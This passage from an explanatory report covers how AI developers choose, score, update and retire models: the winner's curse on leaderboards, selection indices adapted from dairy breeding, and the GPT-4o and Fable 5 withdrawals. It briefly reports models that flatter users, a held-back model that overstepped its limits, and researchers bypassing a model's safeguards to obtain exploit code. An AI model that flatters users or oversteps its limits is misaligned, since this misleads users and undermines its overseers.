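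The large gains come from assuming that the variants' true scores differ. In the paper's example, 50 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The bias given in the appendix is about 56 points. Under the exact formula, the chosen variant leads the average one by 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are measurement error. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead bias and stress that it does not vanish however many votes arrive. The lead persists because the chosen variant really does win more votes than the average one.

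Whether that counts as bias depends on what a reader thinks the leaderboard ranks. Singh and colleagues also simulate a family of models that overtakes one stronger on average by testing several variants and publishing the best, while the stronger family submits only one. This result would mislead a reader who wants to know which company builds better models, but it would mostly be right about which of the two listed models wins more votes, provided that the company releases the variant it listed. Meta did not release the Maverick it had listed, so even the real part of the lead did not help anyone who downloaded the model.

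Nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differ. Taken at face value, the two Aya-Vision-32B scores suggest a spread of more than 20 points, but one pair is very weak evidence. The two Mavericks ranked thirty places apart, so tuning for Arena's voters can evidently produce much larger differences than an ordinary change of settings. For a company that tunes some of its candidates this way, the 50-point figure from the simulation may be too low.

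### Is a real gain in votes a gain in quality?

LMArena called optimising for "millions of people's preferences" a "positive thing" in a statement that The Decoder quoted. Whether users benefit depends on why the chosen variant won.

Suppose a variant's true Arena score is the sum of its answer quality and an appeal unrelated to quality, such as a flattering manner. In this invented example, quality and appeal vary independently among the variants, with spreads of 9 and 12 points, which combine to give the spread of 15 in the table. The best of 27 variants still leads by 37 points. About 13 of those points come from luck, 15 from appeal, and 9 from better answers, so the real improvement in the model is about a quarter of what the score suggests.

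The result is worse if the most appealing variants tend to have lower quality. If the correlation between appeal and quality is below $-0.75$, the winner will on average give worse answers than a variant picked at random. More votes fix the winner's curse, but they cannot reveal flattery, because new voters like the same things as the old ones, so detecting it requires a different measure.

If five identical versions of ChatGPT were each tested on 800,000 users, one in a thousand of its weekly total, the best would show a false lead of only about 0.07 percentage points in its return rate. If OpenAI's test was anywhere near that large, the advantage of HH, the version it chose, was probably real, and OpenAI's mistake was in how it interpreted return visits.

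### Adding up the winners of many A/B tests

Companies also run hundreds of separate A/B tests, launch the versions that did significantly better, and add up the measured gains to see how much the product has improved. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen found in *Winner's Curse* (2018) that totals drawn only from significant experiments overstate the overall effect, and they proposed estimators that remove the upward bias.

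An example shows how large the overstatement can be. A company runs 100 tests on a return rate of about 50%. Ten of the ideas truly raise it by half a percentage point, and the other 90 do nothing. The company launches every version that shows a significant improvement. With small test groups, only changes with a good deal of luck can reach significance:

| Users per group | Real winners | False winners | Sum of measured gains | Sum of true gains |
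|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 8 | 2 | 5.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 25,000 | 2 | 2 | 4.6 points | 1.0 point |

The company overstates its progress by about a third with large groups and reports more than four times the true gain with small ones. If the two rows were two teams in one company, the second would seem to have achieved 85% as much as the first, when it had achieved a quarter as much. Kessler (2024) warns in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, that this problem can lead companies to fund the wrong product groups when they allocate money by the measured impact of launches.

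*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) finds that the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments. Random errors usually cancel in a large total, but here the company has discarded most of the tests in which luck lowered the score. The paper also describes how, when a company uses past tests to choose a launch rule, a rule that exploits chance correlations can look excellent on those tests and do poorly on new ones. For example, under the rule "launch whatever raises first-day returns", first-day returns will seem to predict returns over the week partly because both figures include the same lucky users.

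### Ways to correct for the curse

#### Fresh data

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again after choosing it. Arena does a version of this when it marks an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until fresh votes arrive. If the 1,000 old votes stay in the total, a false lead of 22 points takes 10,000 fresh votes to fall to 2. If only fresh votes count, the false lead disappears at once, but the score is less precise. Its standard error is 7.8 points on 2,000 fresh votes, compared with 6.3 on all 3,000.

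A company running A/B tests can randomly split its users into two halves, pick the winner using one half and estimate its gain using the other. It could also test the winner a second time against the current version. Both methods require more users or time, so companies with many experiments look for corrections that need no new data.

Retesting the chosen variant gives an unbiased score but doesn't improve the choice. To choose better, a developer would have to use the extra votes before picking a variant, for instance by cutting 27 variants to five and collecting another 2,000 votes on each.

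#### Shrinkage

A developer can also correct the score by calculation. *Shrinkage* reduces each measured score's distance from the average by the share that is probably noise. With $\tau = 15$ and 1,000 votes, the real share is 65%, so a measured lead of 37 points becomes 24. Kessler proves that if the company's assumptions about the spread of true effects are correct, this estimate has no winner's curse on average, even though the company looks only at winners. Once the spread is known, a variant's own votes contain all the information about its quality, so knowing that it beat 26 others adds nothing.

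Shrinkage can change which variant wins. Suppose one variant leads the average by 40 points after 1,000 votes and another by 35 after 5,000. Shrinkage reduces the first lead to 26 points and the second to about 32, so the second variant is the better choice despite its lower original score. If every variant has the same number of votes, shrinkage reduces the leads but doesn't change the order.

The weak point is $\tau$, the spread, which the developer must estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse" arising from selection*, recommends a multilevel model, which estimates the spread from the experiments. That works well for a company with hundreds of past tests or 27 scored variants, but three variants provide almost no information about their spread. A candidate that differs in kind from the others, such as one tuned for voters,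 may also deserve its high score, so shrinkage could take away a real lead.

Other methods adjust the winner's confidence interval and leave its score unchanged. *MUSE* describes frameworks that calculate the interval conditional on the result having been selected, so that it remains valid for winners. This would suit a leaderboard, where readers need to know how much to trust the top entry.

#### Disclosing the number of variants

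An outsider who sees only a single score cannot make either correction. If the company also disclosed that it had tested 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, a reader could work out that the false lead is between zero and 22 points, but could not narrow that range without knowing how much the variants differ. If the company published every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, the reader could also estimate that difference, $\tau$, from the spread of the scores.

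Counting variants is not straightforward, though. Companies may test candidates for several models at once, as Meta may have done before Llama 4, and it is unclear whether variants that differ only in their system prompts should count separately. A company could also do most of its selection privately on Arena's past prompts and submit a single finalist, in which case it would disclose only one variant.

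Their other proposal, a limit of perhaps three private variants, would reduce the false lead for identical variants from 22 points to 9. But it would also reduce the real gain. With $\tau = 15$, the best of three is truly 10 points above average, compared with 24 for the best of 27. If votes measured quality well, requiring fresh votes would be the better rule, because it removes the luck and keeps the improvement. A limit would then leave users with worse models to keep the ranking cleaner. The case for a limit is stronger if much of what developers select for on Arena is appeal, because users then lose less when developers have fewer variants to choose from.

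## How can several conflicting measures be combined into one launch decision?

A developer usually has several scores for each candidate model, and they seldom all favour the same one. One version may please users more while another is more honest about its mistakes. The developer then has to decide how much honesty to give up for a gain in user satisfaction.

Plant and animal breeders have had to weigh conflicting measures since at least the 1930s. A dairy farmer wants cows that give a lot of milk, conceive easily and stay healthy, but the cows that give the most milk may be less fertile and less healthy. Breeders developed a mathematical theory for choosing among animals that are strong in some traits and weak in others, and much of it applies to AI models. They also have a long record of what happens when selection ignores an important trait.

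### Three ways to choose

*The Efficiency of Three Methods of Selection* (Hazel and Lush, 1943) compares the methods by how much genetic improvement each gives for the same time and effort.

In *tandem selection*, the breeder improves one trait for several generations and then turns to the next. A developer would do the same by choosing one release for charm and the next for accuracy. In *independent culling*, the breeder sets a minimum for every trait and discards any animal that misses one. Launch gates work this way. The third method uses a *selection index*, a weighted sum of all the measurements. The breeder chooses the animal with the highest total, so a strength in one trait can make up for a weakness in another.

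Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022) report in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* that several researchers have found the index gives a larger gain than the other two methods under certain conditions, such as when traits follow a bell curve. The result also assumes that the breeder has chosen the right weights.

### How to set the weights

Smith worked out the best weights for plant varieties in 1936, and Hazel extended the method to breeding animals in 1943. For models, the method needs five ingredients:

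- $g$, the candidate's true qualities, each expressed as a difference from the average candidate;
- $x$, the measured scores, which equal the true qualities plus measurement error;
- $a$, the value that the developer places on one unit of each quality;
- $G$, a table of how the true qualities vary among candidates, with the variance of each quality on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere;
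- $P$, the same table for the measured scores, which equals $G$ plus the variances of the measurement errors.

The developer wants a high value of $a^\top g$, the true qualities weighted by their values, but it sees only $x$. So it ranks candidates by an index $b^\top x$ and looks for the best weights $b$. The covariance between the index and the goal is $b^\top G a$, and the variance of the index is $b^\top P b$. Choosing the candidate with the highest index therefore improves the goal, on average, by

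$$i\,\frac{b^\top G a}{\sqrt{b^\top P b}}$$

where $i$ is the expected lead of the best candidate in standard deviations. This is the $e(N)$ of the previous section, or 1.54 for ten candidates. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero shows that $Pb$ must be proportional to $Ga$. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer can use

$$b = P^{-1}Ga$$

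The expected gain in each separate quality is then

$$\frac{i\,G b}{\sqrt{b^\top P b}}$$

With only one measure, the formula's weight is the true variance divided by the measured variance, which is the shrinkage factor from the previous section (breeders call it *heritability*). With several measures and no measurement error, $P$ equals $G$ and the weights are the developer's values. The formula therefore differs from a sum weighted by those values only because measurements are noisy.

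A trait's weight in the index can differ greatly from its economic value. In an example from Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa on commercial egg-laying poultry, a unit of laying rate was worth 19.54 and a unit of egg weight 17.01, but the index gave laying rate a weight of 1.82 and egg weight 3.25. By their figures, about 41% of the variation in egg weight was genetic, compared with 12% for laying rate, so a high egg weight was a much more reliable sign of a good bird.

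### A worked example with satisfaction and honesty

Suppose that a developer has ten candidates and measures two qualities, satisfaction and honesty. Each has a true variance of 1 among the candidates, and their covariance is −0.5, so the more pleasing candidates tend to be less honest. A large user trial measures satisfaction with an error variance of 0.25. A small offline test measures honesty with an error variance of 1. The developer values both equally. All these numbers are invented. Then

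$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&-0.5\\-0.5&2\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}0.56\\0.39\end{pmatrix}$$

If a candidate scores one point higher on satisfaction and the same on honesty, its true satisfaction is probably about 0.78 points higher and its true honesty 0.22 points lower, so the extra point is worth a net 0.56. If it instead scores one point higher on honesty and the same on satisfaction, its true honesty is probably 0.44 points higher and its true satisfaction 0.06 points lower, so the extra point is worth about 0.39.

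The table compares this index with other rules. Gains are in standard deviations of true quality, relative to the average candidate. The sums use unrounded figures, and the row for the minimum is approximate.

| How the developer chooses from ten | Satisfaction | Honesty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest satisfaction score | +1.38 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Highest satisfaction score among those with above-average honesty scores | +0.67 | +0.21 | +0.88 |
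| Highest plain sum of the two scores | +0.51 | +0.51 | +1.03 |
| Highest index | +0.81 | +0.25 | +1.06 |
| Highest index that holds honesty fixed | +1.03 | 0 | +1.03 |

Choosing on satisfaction alone seriously reduces honesty as a side effect. Adding a minimum for honesty helps, but the index does better on both qualities. A developer that chose on satisfaction in one round and honesty in the next would also do worse than with the index, gaining about 0.83 in satisfaction and 0.40 in honesty over the two rounds, compared with 1.62 and 0.50 from using the index twice.

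The last three rows have almost the same sum but divide it very differently. Most of the benefit comes from giving honesty any weight at all, and the exact weights mostly determine which quality improves. So developers who can't agree on precise weights still have good reason to use rough ones.

These gains are relative to the average candidate, which may be worse than the model people already use. A developer would therefore need to score the current model on the same index and keep it if no candidate scores higher.

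#### Holding one quality fixed

The last row of the table is a *restricted index*, which Kempthorne and Nordskog developed in *Restricted Selection Indices* (1959) for breeders who want to improve some traits without changing others. Keeping honesty fixed requires the second entry of $Gb$, which is $-0.5\,b_1 + b_2$, to be zero, so honesty gets half the weight of satisfaction.

The restriction favors honesty less than the ordinary index does, even though it sounds like a strong commitment to honesty. It is the best rule for a developer who values a unit of honesty at 80% of a unit of satisfaction. In *Genetic change of multiple traits*, course notes for animal breeders, van der Werf (2005) recommends checking the values implied by any desired result. In his example, heavier beef cattle also tend to eat more. To reduce feed intake at all, a breeder has to value a one-unit reduction in feed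 at about ten units of weight. Van der Werf considers more than one unit excessive, so the breeder would do better to let the cattle eat a little more.

A restricted index also protects honesty only on average. A model's score on the index doesn't help predict its true honesty, so in half of all launches the chosen model will be less honest than the average candidate. This happens in about 40% of launches with the ordinary index and about 77% when models are chosen on satisfaction alone. A breeder who selects hundreds of bulls can rely on the average, but a developer usually releases one model and needs to check that model's honesty.

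#### Measuring honesty better

Improving the measurements can matter more than adjusting the weights. If the developer made its honesty test as precise as its user trial, reducing the error variance from 1 to 0.25, the best index would gain 0.63 on each quality, and the sum of the gains would rise from 1.06 to 1.26. Where the error comes from having too few test questions, the developer can reduce it by writing more questions.

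### What happened when dairy breeders left out fertility

Annual milk production per Holstein cow in the United States rose 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. Although no one is known to have bred cows for lower fertility, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days over the same period, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019).

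The evidence that breeding caused the decline in fertility is unusually good. The University of Minnesota had kept one herd without selection since 1964 and bred a second herd for milk under the same conditions. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected herd, while the other followed the national trend, so poorer feeding or housing can't be the main explanation. Ma and colleagues also found that the parts of the genome affected by selection contained 198 genes with known roles in fertility, and that the link between higher milk yield and lower pregnancy rates was stronger there than across the genome as a whole. They suspect that selection for milk also weakened the cows' immunity, since selected cattle had higher veterinary bills.

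Breeders ignored fertility partly because they expected better farm management to make up for any genetic loss, an assumption that *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* calls "in hindsight, not true". The genetic signal was also weak. *Daughter pregnancy rate* is the share of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in each 21-day period. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites estimates that only 4% of the variation in this rate was genetic and that its genetic correlation with protein yield was −0.18. At that correlation, a gain of one standard deviation in protein lowers fertility by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The loss in any one year was easy to miss, but it built up over 40 years of breeding.

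Using an index didn't prevent this, because an index protects only the traits it includes. The US Department of Agriculture published its first national genetic index in 1971, according to *Lifetime Merit Indexes*, a history by the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding. In 1994 it introduced an index of lifetime profit, now called Net Merit. That index did not include daughter pregnancy rate until 2003, when official genetic evaluations of the trait began.

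*Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) gave daughter pregnancy rate 7% of the total emphasis and two measures of easy calving 2% each, mainly by reducing the emphasis on milk volume and productive life. The ranking of recently tested bulls changed little, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new rankings. This may be partly because productive life already reflected fertility, since farmers tend to get rid of cows that don't conceive.

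Fertility has since improved. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* credits the inclusion of fertility in indexes such as Net Merit, along with genetic testing. But *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* dates the rise in pregnancy rates from 2000, before the index changed, and notes that actual rates improved faster than the genetics. Better insemination programmes must therefore explain some of the recovery. Genes still matter a good deal, though. Among cows that had calved once, the quarter with the best genetic scores for pregnancy rate conceived 30 days sooner than the worst quarter under the same management, a difference as large as the 40-year decline.

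#### A quality that the developer knows about but doesn't measure

OpenAI's April 2025 launch followed a similar pattern over a much shorter period. Staff knew about the risk of sycophancy, but the launch process didn't test for it. The index formula shows why knowing about a problem isn't enough.

Suppose the developer in the worked example values honesty but measures only satisfaction. van der Werf explains that a breeder can allow for an unmeasured trait by adjusting the value of a measured one. Each unit of true satisfaction comes with half a unit less honesty, so the value of satisfaction falls from 1 to 0.5. With only one measure, any positive value gives the same ranking, so the developer chooses the same candidate as before and loses the same 0.69 of honesty. If it valued honesty more than twice as much as satisfaction, the adjusted value would be negative, and the candidate that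 users liked least would rank first. No sensible company would release that candidate, so in practice the developer has to measure honesty.

### Single criteria and launch gates

Online companies use something similar to the index in A/B tests. Kohavi and Longbotham call a test's main metric the *overall evaluation criterion*, and it may be a weighted combination of several objectives. Choosing it requires a company to decide how much one result is worth relative to another before seeing the data. With hundreds of thousands of users in each group, the random error in a return rate is small, so weighting each metric by how much it is worth comes close to the best index.

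That covers only random error. Users can also return because a model flatters them, and the index formula counts any such gap between a metric and the quality it stands for as error, which a larger trial doesn't remove. Most criteria of this kind also leave out whatever the trial can't record. A developer that wants to include honesty has to add results from offline tests. These are usually much noisier, and a noisy score should count for less than its value suggests.

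Unlike launch gates, an index assumes that qualities trade off at a constant rate, so enough satisfaction can make up for any amount of dishonesty. Van der Werf accepts that this assumption can fail for a breeding company, because customers may refuse animals that fall below an acceptable level on one trait, however good the rest are. He still prefers the index when departures from a constant rate are small.

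No gain in helpfulness would make up for a model's willingness to help with biological weapons, so a gate, which rejects any candidate that fails it, suits that case. Flattery and overconfidence come in degrees, and nearly every model shows some. A pass mark suits these flaws poorly because it rejects a candidate just below the mark and counts nothing against one just above it, even though the two barely differ.

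A lenient gate can also let the quality it measures decline. Suppose the developer in the example rejects only candidates whose honesty score is more than one standard deviation below average, about a sixth of them, and picks the most satisfying of the rest. It gains about 1.15 in satisfaction and loses about 0.33 in honesty. Because candidates get no credit for scoring above the pass mark, honesty could drift down towards it over repeated launches.

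Strict gates can reject every candidate when there are only a few. If three candidates each have an independent 50% chance of passing, all three will fail one time in eight. The developer then has to delay the launch, waive a gate or train another model.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, shows how gates and weighted scores can work together. The persistence that helped it finish tasks also led it to overstep, so finishing tasks and staying within limits have a negative covariance. An index that included both would discount the gains in finished tasks, but a large enough gain could still outweigh the overstepping. A gate for overstepping would prevent that. A reasonable scheme would use gates for conduct that no benefit could excuse, and an index to choose among the candidates that pass. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly this scheme, applying safety gates and then judging everything else without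 explicit weights.

### How far does the comparison with breeding hold?

#### Models are easier to copy

A released model is an exact copy of the chosen candidate, so everything measured in the tests carries over to users, provided the developer also ships the same system prompt and settings. By contrast, a bull passes only half of its genetic value to each calf, and some of what makes an animal good isn't heritable.

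This makes the theory simpler. Kempthorne and Nordskog point out that Smith's original argument was about plant varieties that reproduce themselves and involved essentially no genetic theory. It requires only that qualities vary, measurements contain errors, and someone has to choose. Choosing a model is therefore more like choosing a wheat variety than breeding cattle.

#### Developers have few candidates

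Even the 27 Meta variants that Singh and colleagues counted are a small group. Any selection rule, good or bad, has a larger effect when there are more candidates. If the worked example had 27 candidates instead of ten, choosing on satisfaction alone would raise satisfaction by 1.79 and lower honesty by 0.89.

Having only a few candidates also lets people examine each one closely. Nobody can do that with thousands of young bulls, but OpenAI's testers can spend days talking to five finalists. They may find a fault that no metric covers, as some of them did in April 2025. With so few candidates, an index is probably more useful for checking people's judgement than for replacing it. If the testers' judgement conflicts with the index, the developer should find out why before launching.

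#### Nobody knows the covariances well

Breeders estimate $G$ from large numbers of related animals. van der Werf reports calculations of how many animals they need before including a second trait, useful only for predicting the first, does more good than harm. The number ranges from 80 to 17,800, depending on how much the second trait adds.

A developer with ten candidates gets much less reliable estimates. Even if it measured every quality perfectly, a true correlation of −0.5 between two qualities could easily show up as anything from −0.86 to +0.19. It could pool results from past candidates, but a new training method may change how the qualities are related and make the old estimates out of date.

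Mistakes in $G$ may do little harm to the choice but make the forecast of gains badly wrong. Suppose the developer believes that satisfaction and honesty have a correlation of +0.5, when it is −0.5. It would choose weights in the ratio of two to one and expect to gain 1.28 in satisfaction and 1.03 in honesty. It would actually gain 1.03 in satisfaction and nothing in honesty. The sum is still close to the best possible, but anyone who had promised users a more honest model would be wrong.

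Restricted indices are more fragile because they depend on the covariance to hold a quality constant. If the developer thinks the correlation is −0.2, its "fixed" honesty will fall by about 0.43. A developer that wants to protect honesty should therefore retest the winner on fresh questions rather than rely on the formula.

#### Someone has to choose the values

Net Merit puts a cow's traits into a common unit, money, by estimating the profit she will bring over her lifetime. But Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa note that breeders rarely know the exact economic values of traits, and that these values change with time and place. A chatbot developer has no common unit for a thumbs-up and an honest answer. Expected revenue could serve as one, but it would give little weight to harms to people other than the customer.

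Some methods, such as the *eigen selection index*, avoid using values. The index finds the combination of measurements most strongly correlated with a combination of true qualities, which in effect favours whatever the breeder can measure best. Applied directly to the worked example, it gives honesty a slightly negative weight, because satisfaction is easier to measure and the two conflict. Users can change the signs by hand, but doing so brings their values back into the calculation.

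A manager can also choose the values to favour a particular candidate. Suppose candidate A scores 2.0 on satisfaction and −1.0 on honesty, and candidate B scores 0.8 and 0.9. With equal values, B wins by 0.79 to 0.72. If the manager values satisfaction just 10% more than honesty, A wins by 0.88 to 0.85. Nobody could show that the extra 10% was unreasonable. Van der Werf warns that the best choice becomes very sensitive to the values when a breeder wants two traits to move against their natural correlation. That is probably the situation with satisfaction and honesty.

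One safeguard is to set the weights before anyone sees the scores. The dairy industry does this publicly for Net Merit. Government scientists drafted the 2025 revision in the summer of 2024, industry and university experts discussed it, and the Council's board approved it that December, according to The Bullvine's *Archive for Net Merit 2025*. The new formula, which took effect in April, raised the emphasis on butterfat from 28.6% to 31.8%, cut protein from 19.6% to 13.0%, and left fertility at 6.8%. Bull owners could see the weights and argue with them, but they had to do so before the final ranking.

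However, published percentages depend on which candidates were used to calculate them. *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (VanRaden, Toghiani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the emphasis on each trait from the spread of predicted values among young Holstein bulls born in 2024, and the emphasis would be different for older animals. Similarly, an AI developer could announce that honesty makes up a third of its index, but if all the finalists have the same honesty score, satisfaction will decide the launch. For honesty to affect the decision, the developer would need to produce candidates that differ in it.

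### Do developers use an index?

Companies' published launch accounts don't describe a single index that combines several measures. OpenAI describes overall judgements and gives scores without weights, and Meta's researchers reported engagement breadth and depth as separate results. A company could still be using an index privately, since none of them publishes its full launch procedure.

The weights that developers give to reward signals in training are selection-index weights only if someone has worked out how noisy each signal is and how the signals vary together. The weakened reward signal behind the April 2025 update suggests that at least one set of weights was chosen without that information.

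## How are released models updated, withdrawn and retired?

After releasing a model, a developer can rewrite its system prompt, put a new version under the same name, send some messages to a different model, or suspend or permanently end access. Users' reactions drive many of the smaller changes. Decisions to remove a model depend more on serving costs, the share of people still using it and, in one 2026 case, a government order.

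### Changing a model under the same name

The quickest way to change a released model's behaviour is to edit its system prompt, as OpenAI did on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, on 10 February, OpenAI updated the model again to make its answers "more measured and grounded in tone". OpenAI announced the January change only for ChatGPT, but the February one also reached the API, which suggests that it altered the model itself the second time. OpenAI did not mention any connection between the two updates, so the second may have corrected the first or dealt with a different complaint.

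Companies that build software on OpenAI's models can avoid such surprises by using a *snapshot*, a dated version that stays fixed. OpenAI also offers a label, chat-latest, that always points to the model paying ChatGPT users currently get. OpenAI replaced the model behind that label on 7 October 2026, and it recommends its GPT-6 models for finished products. People who use ChatGPT itself cannot choose a snapshot.

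One name can also cover different models on the same day. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's announcements. The change applied to Free and Go users and to people who hadn't signed in. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit. The main paid version may already have been less flattering, but OpenAI published no figures for either version.

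### Sending messages to a different model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a *router*, software that decides which version of the model should answer each message. The router failed for several hours on the first full day, and Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was, according to VentureBeat. Many people's first impression of GPT-5 therefore partly reflected the router's failure.

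In late September, as a safety measure, OpenAI began routing some messages to a different model. When a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would do this whichever model the user had picked. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Nick Turley said that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. On 3 October OpenAI began sending these messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said now handled them just as well as the slower reasoning model.

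Routing lets a developer keep an older model available while protecting people from its worst fault. But many people who still chose GPT-4o wanted it for the conversations that OpenAI was now routing to another model. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 8% of those with enough text to classify were mainly about routing, safety filters and other changes that users felt had made the model worse.

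### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

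The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same problems. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the method exposed nothing special to Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

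Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With OpenAI's safety router, users had to ask whether they had been switched to another model.

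When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions only until 7 July and charge separately for it after that. Following complaints online, it extended subscribers' access to 12 July (Android Authority, 2026). It then announced that Max and Team Premium plans would permanently include Fable 5 from 20 July, for up to half of their usage limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the original plan to a shortage of computing capacity and the reversal to competition, chiefly from GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers paying $100 or $200 a month had little reason to stay if their plan left out the company's best model. Complaints may have contributed to the reversal, but the threat of losing subscribers is probably the better explanation.

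### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first did so on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it as the default after 451 days. OpenAI removed several other models the same day, including o3 and GPT-4.1, without a transition period. Within 24 hours it had restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, who at first had to turn on a "legacy models" setting to use it. Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on "was a mistake".

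OpenAI restored the model while it was short of capacity. Use of reasoning models had suddenly risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers, more than three times the earlier share in each group, and Altman warned of a severe strain. Running an additional, older model added to that strain, so OpenAI must have thought that angering customers by keeping it withdrawn would do more harm.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o for the second time, and the removal took effect on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back after the first removal because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said newer models now had improved personalities and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite safety as a reason, although it had earlier described GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to foster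 unhealthy emotional reliance.

The 0.1% usage figure is less informative than it looks. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that it represents about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, the number would be nearer 800,000. The share also depends on how many users could choose GPT-4o, and free users had not been able to since August. If one user in twenty paid (a hypothetical figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. Safety routing had also made GPT-4o less useful for emotional conversations. A developer's own decisions can therefore lower the usage figure that it later cites as a reason for retirement.

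A company might retire a model that 2% of its customers still use. Each model on offer needs its own chips, with spare capacity for busy hours, however few people use it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. If so, such a model could take up nearly as much of the company's effort as some of its popular ones.

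#### Which GPT-4o survived in the API

After the retirement, some users built their own chat programs on the API, where GPT-4o was still available, but the version they could use there was probably not the one they missed. In March 2025 OpenAI had made the current ChatGPT version available in the API as chatgpt-4o-latest, a label that moved to newer versions as they came out, and said it planned to bring the same improvements to a dated snapshot. According to Wu, it never did. OpenAI removed the label on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. The newest remaining snapshot was from November 2024, before the updates of early 2025 made the model warmer and more flattering.

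VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI considered chatgpt-4o-latest an old system with relatively low use. GPT-4o cost twice as much as GPT-5.1 for input and the same for output, so price gave software companies little reason to keep using it.

### How much notice users get

OpenAI gives its API customers more warning than it gives ChatGPT users. As of November 2026, it promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model in the API, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. It may shut down models with "preview" in their names with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods.

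| Model | Entered ChatGPT | Left ChatGPT | API shutdown | API notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | None announced | – |

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's remaining snapshots three months' notice, half of what its policy promises. It announced their shutdown on 14 October 2026 without giving a safety or legal reason, and it gave GPT-4.1 the same notice. Neither appears to be a specialised variant, so OpenAI seems to have fallen short of its policy. In *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it made an earlier round of API retirements to "improve reliability and simplify model selection".

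The table also shows that models now stay in ChatGPT for less time. GPT-4o lasted 641 days, while GPT-5.5 lasted about six months and GPT-5.1 four. GPT-5.5 was retired from ChatGPT in October but remains available in the API and in a product for life-science research.

After the August 2025 protest, OpenAI promised substantial notice before removing models again. When it launched GPT-5.1, it said it would give people ample space to evaluate new models, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*. It then gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice. Notice periods for later retirements have been longer, with 30 days for GPT-4.5, 90 days for o3 and, according to Quartz (2026), about three months for paying users of GPT-5.3.

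Business customers have generally had longer to switch models. They could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Enterprise and university administrators can also switch on some older models for a limited time while they move their work. When anyone else reopens an old conversation, a newer model now writes the replies.

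Abrupt removal is hardest on the people whose reliance on a model is a concern. In August 2025, Willison relayed the point that a chatbot should be more careful with life advice, but that losing this help without warning could be an unpleasant shock to someone who relies on it. A clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez thought some users might grieve as they would for a friend. If a developer retires a model partly because people depend on it too much, a longer and better-supported transition matters more than it would for a spreadsheet program.

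#### Keeping the weights

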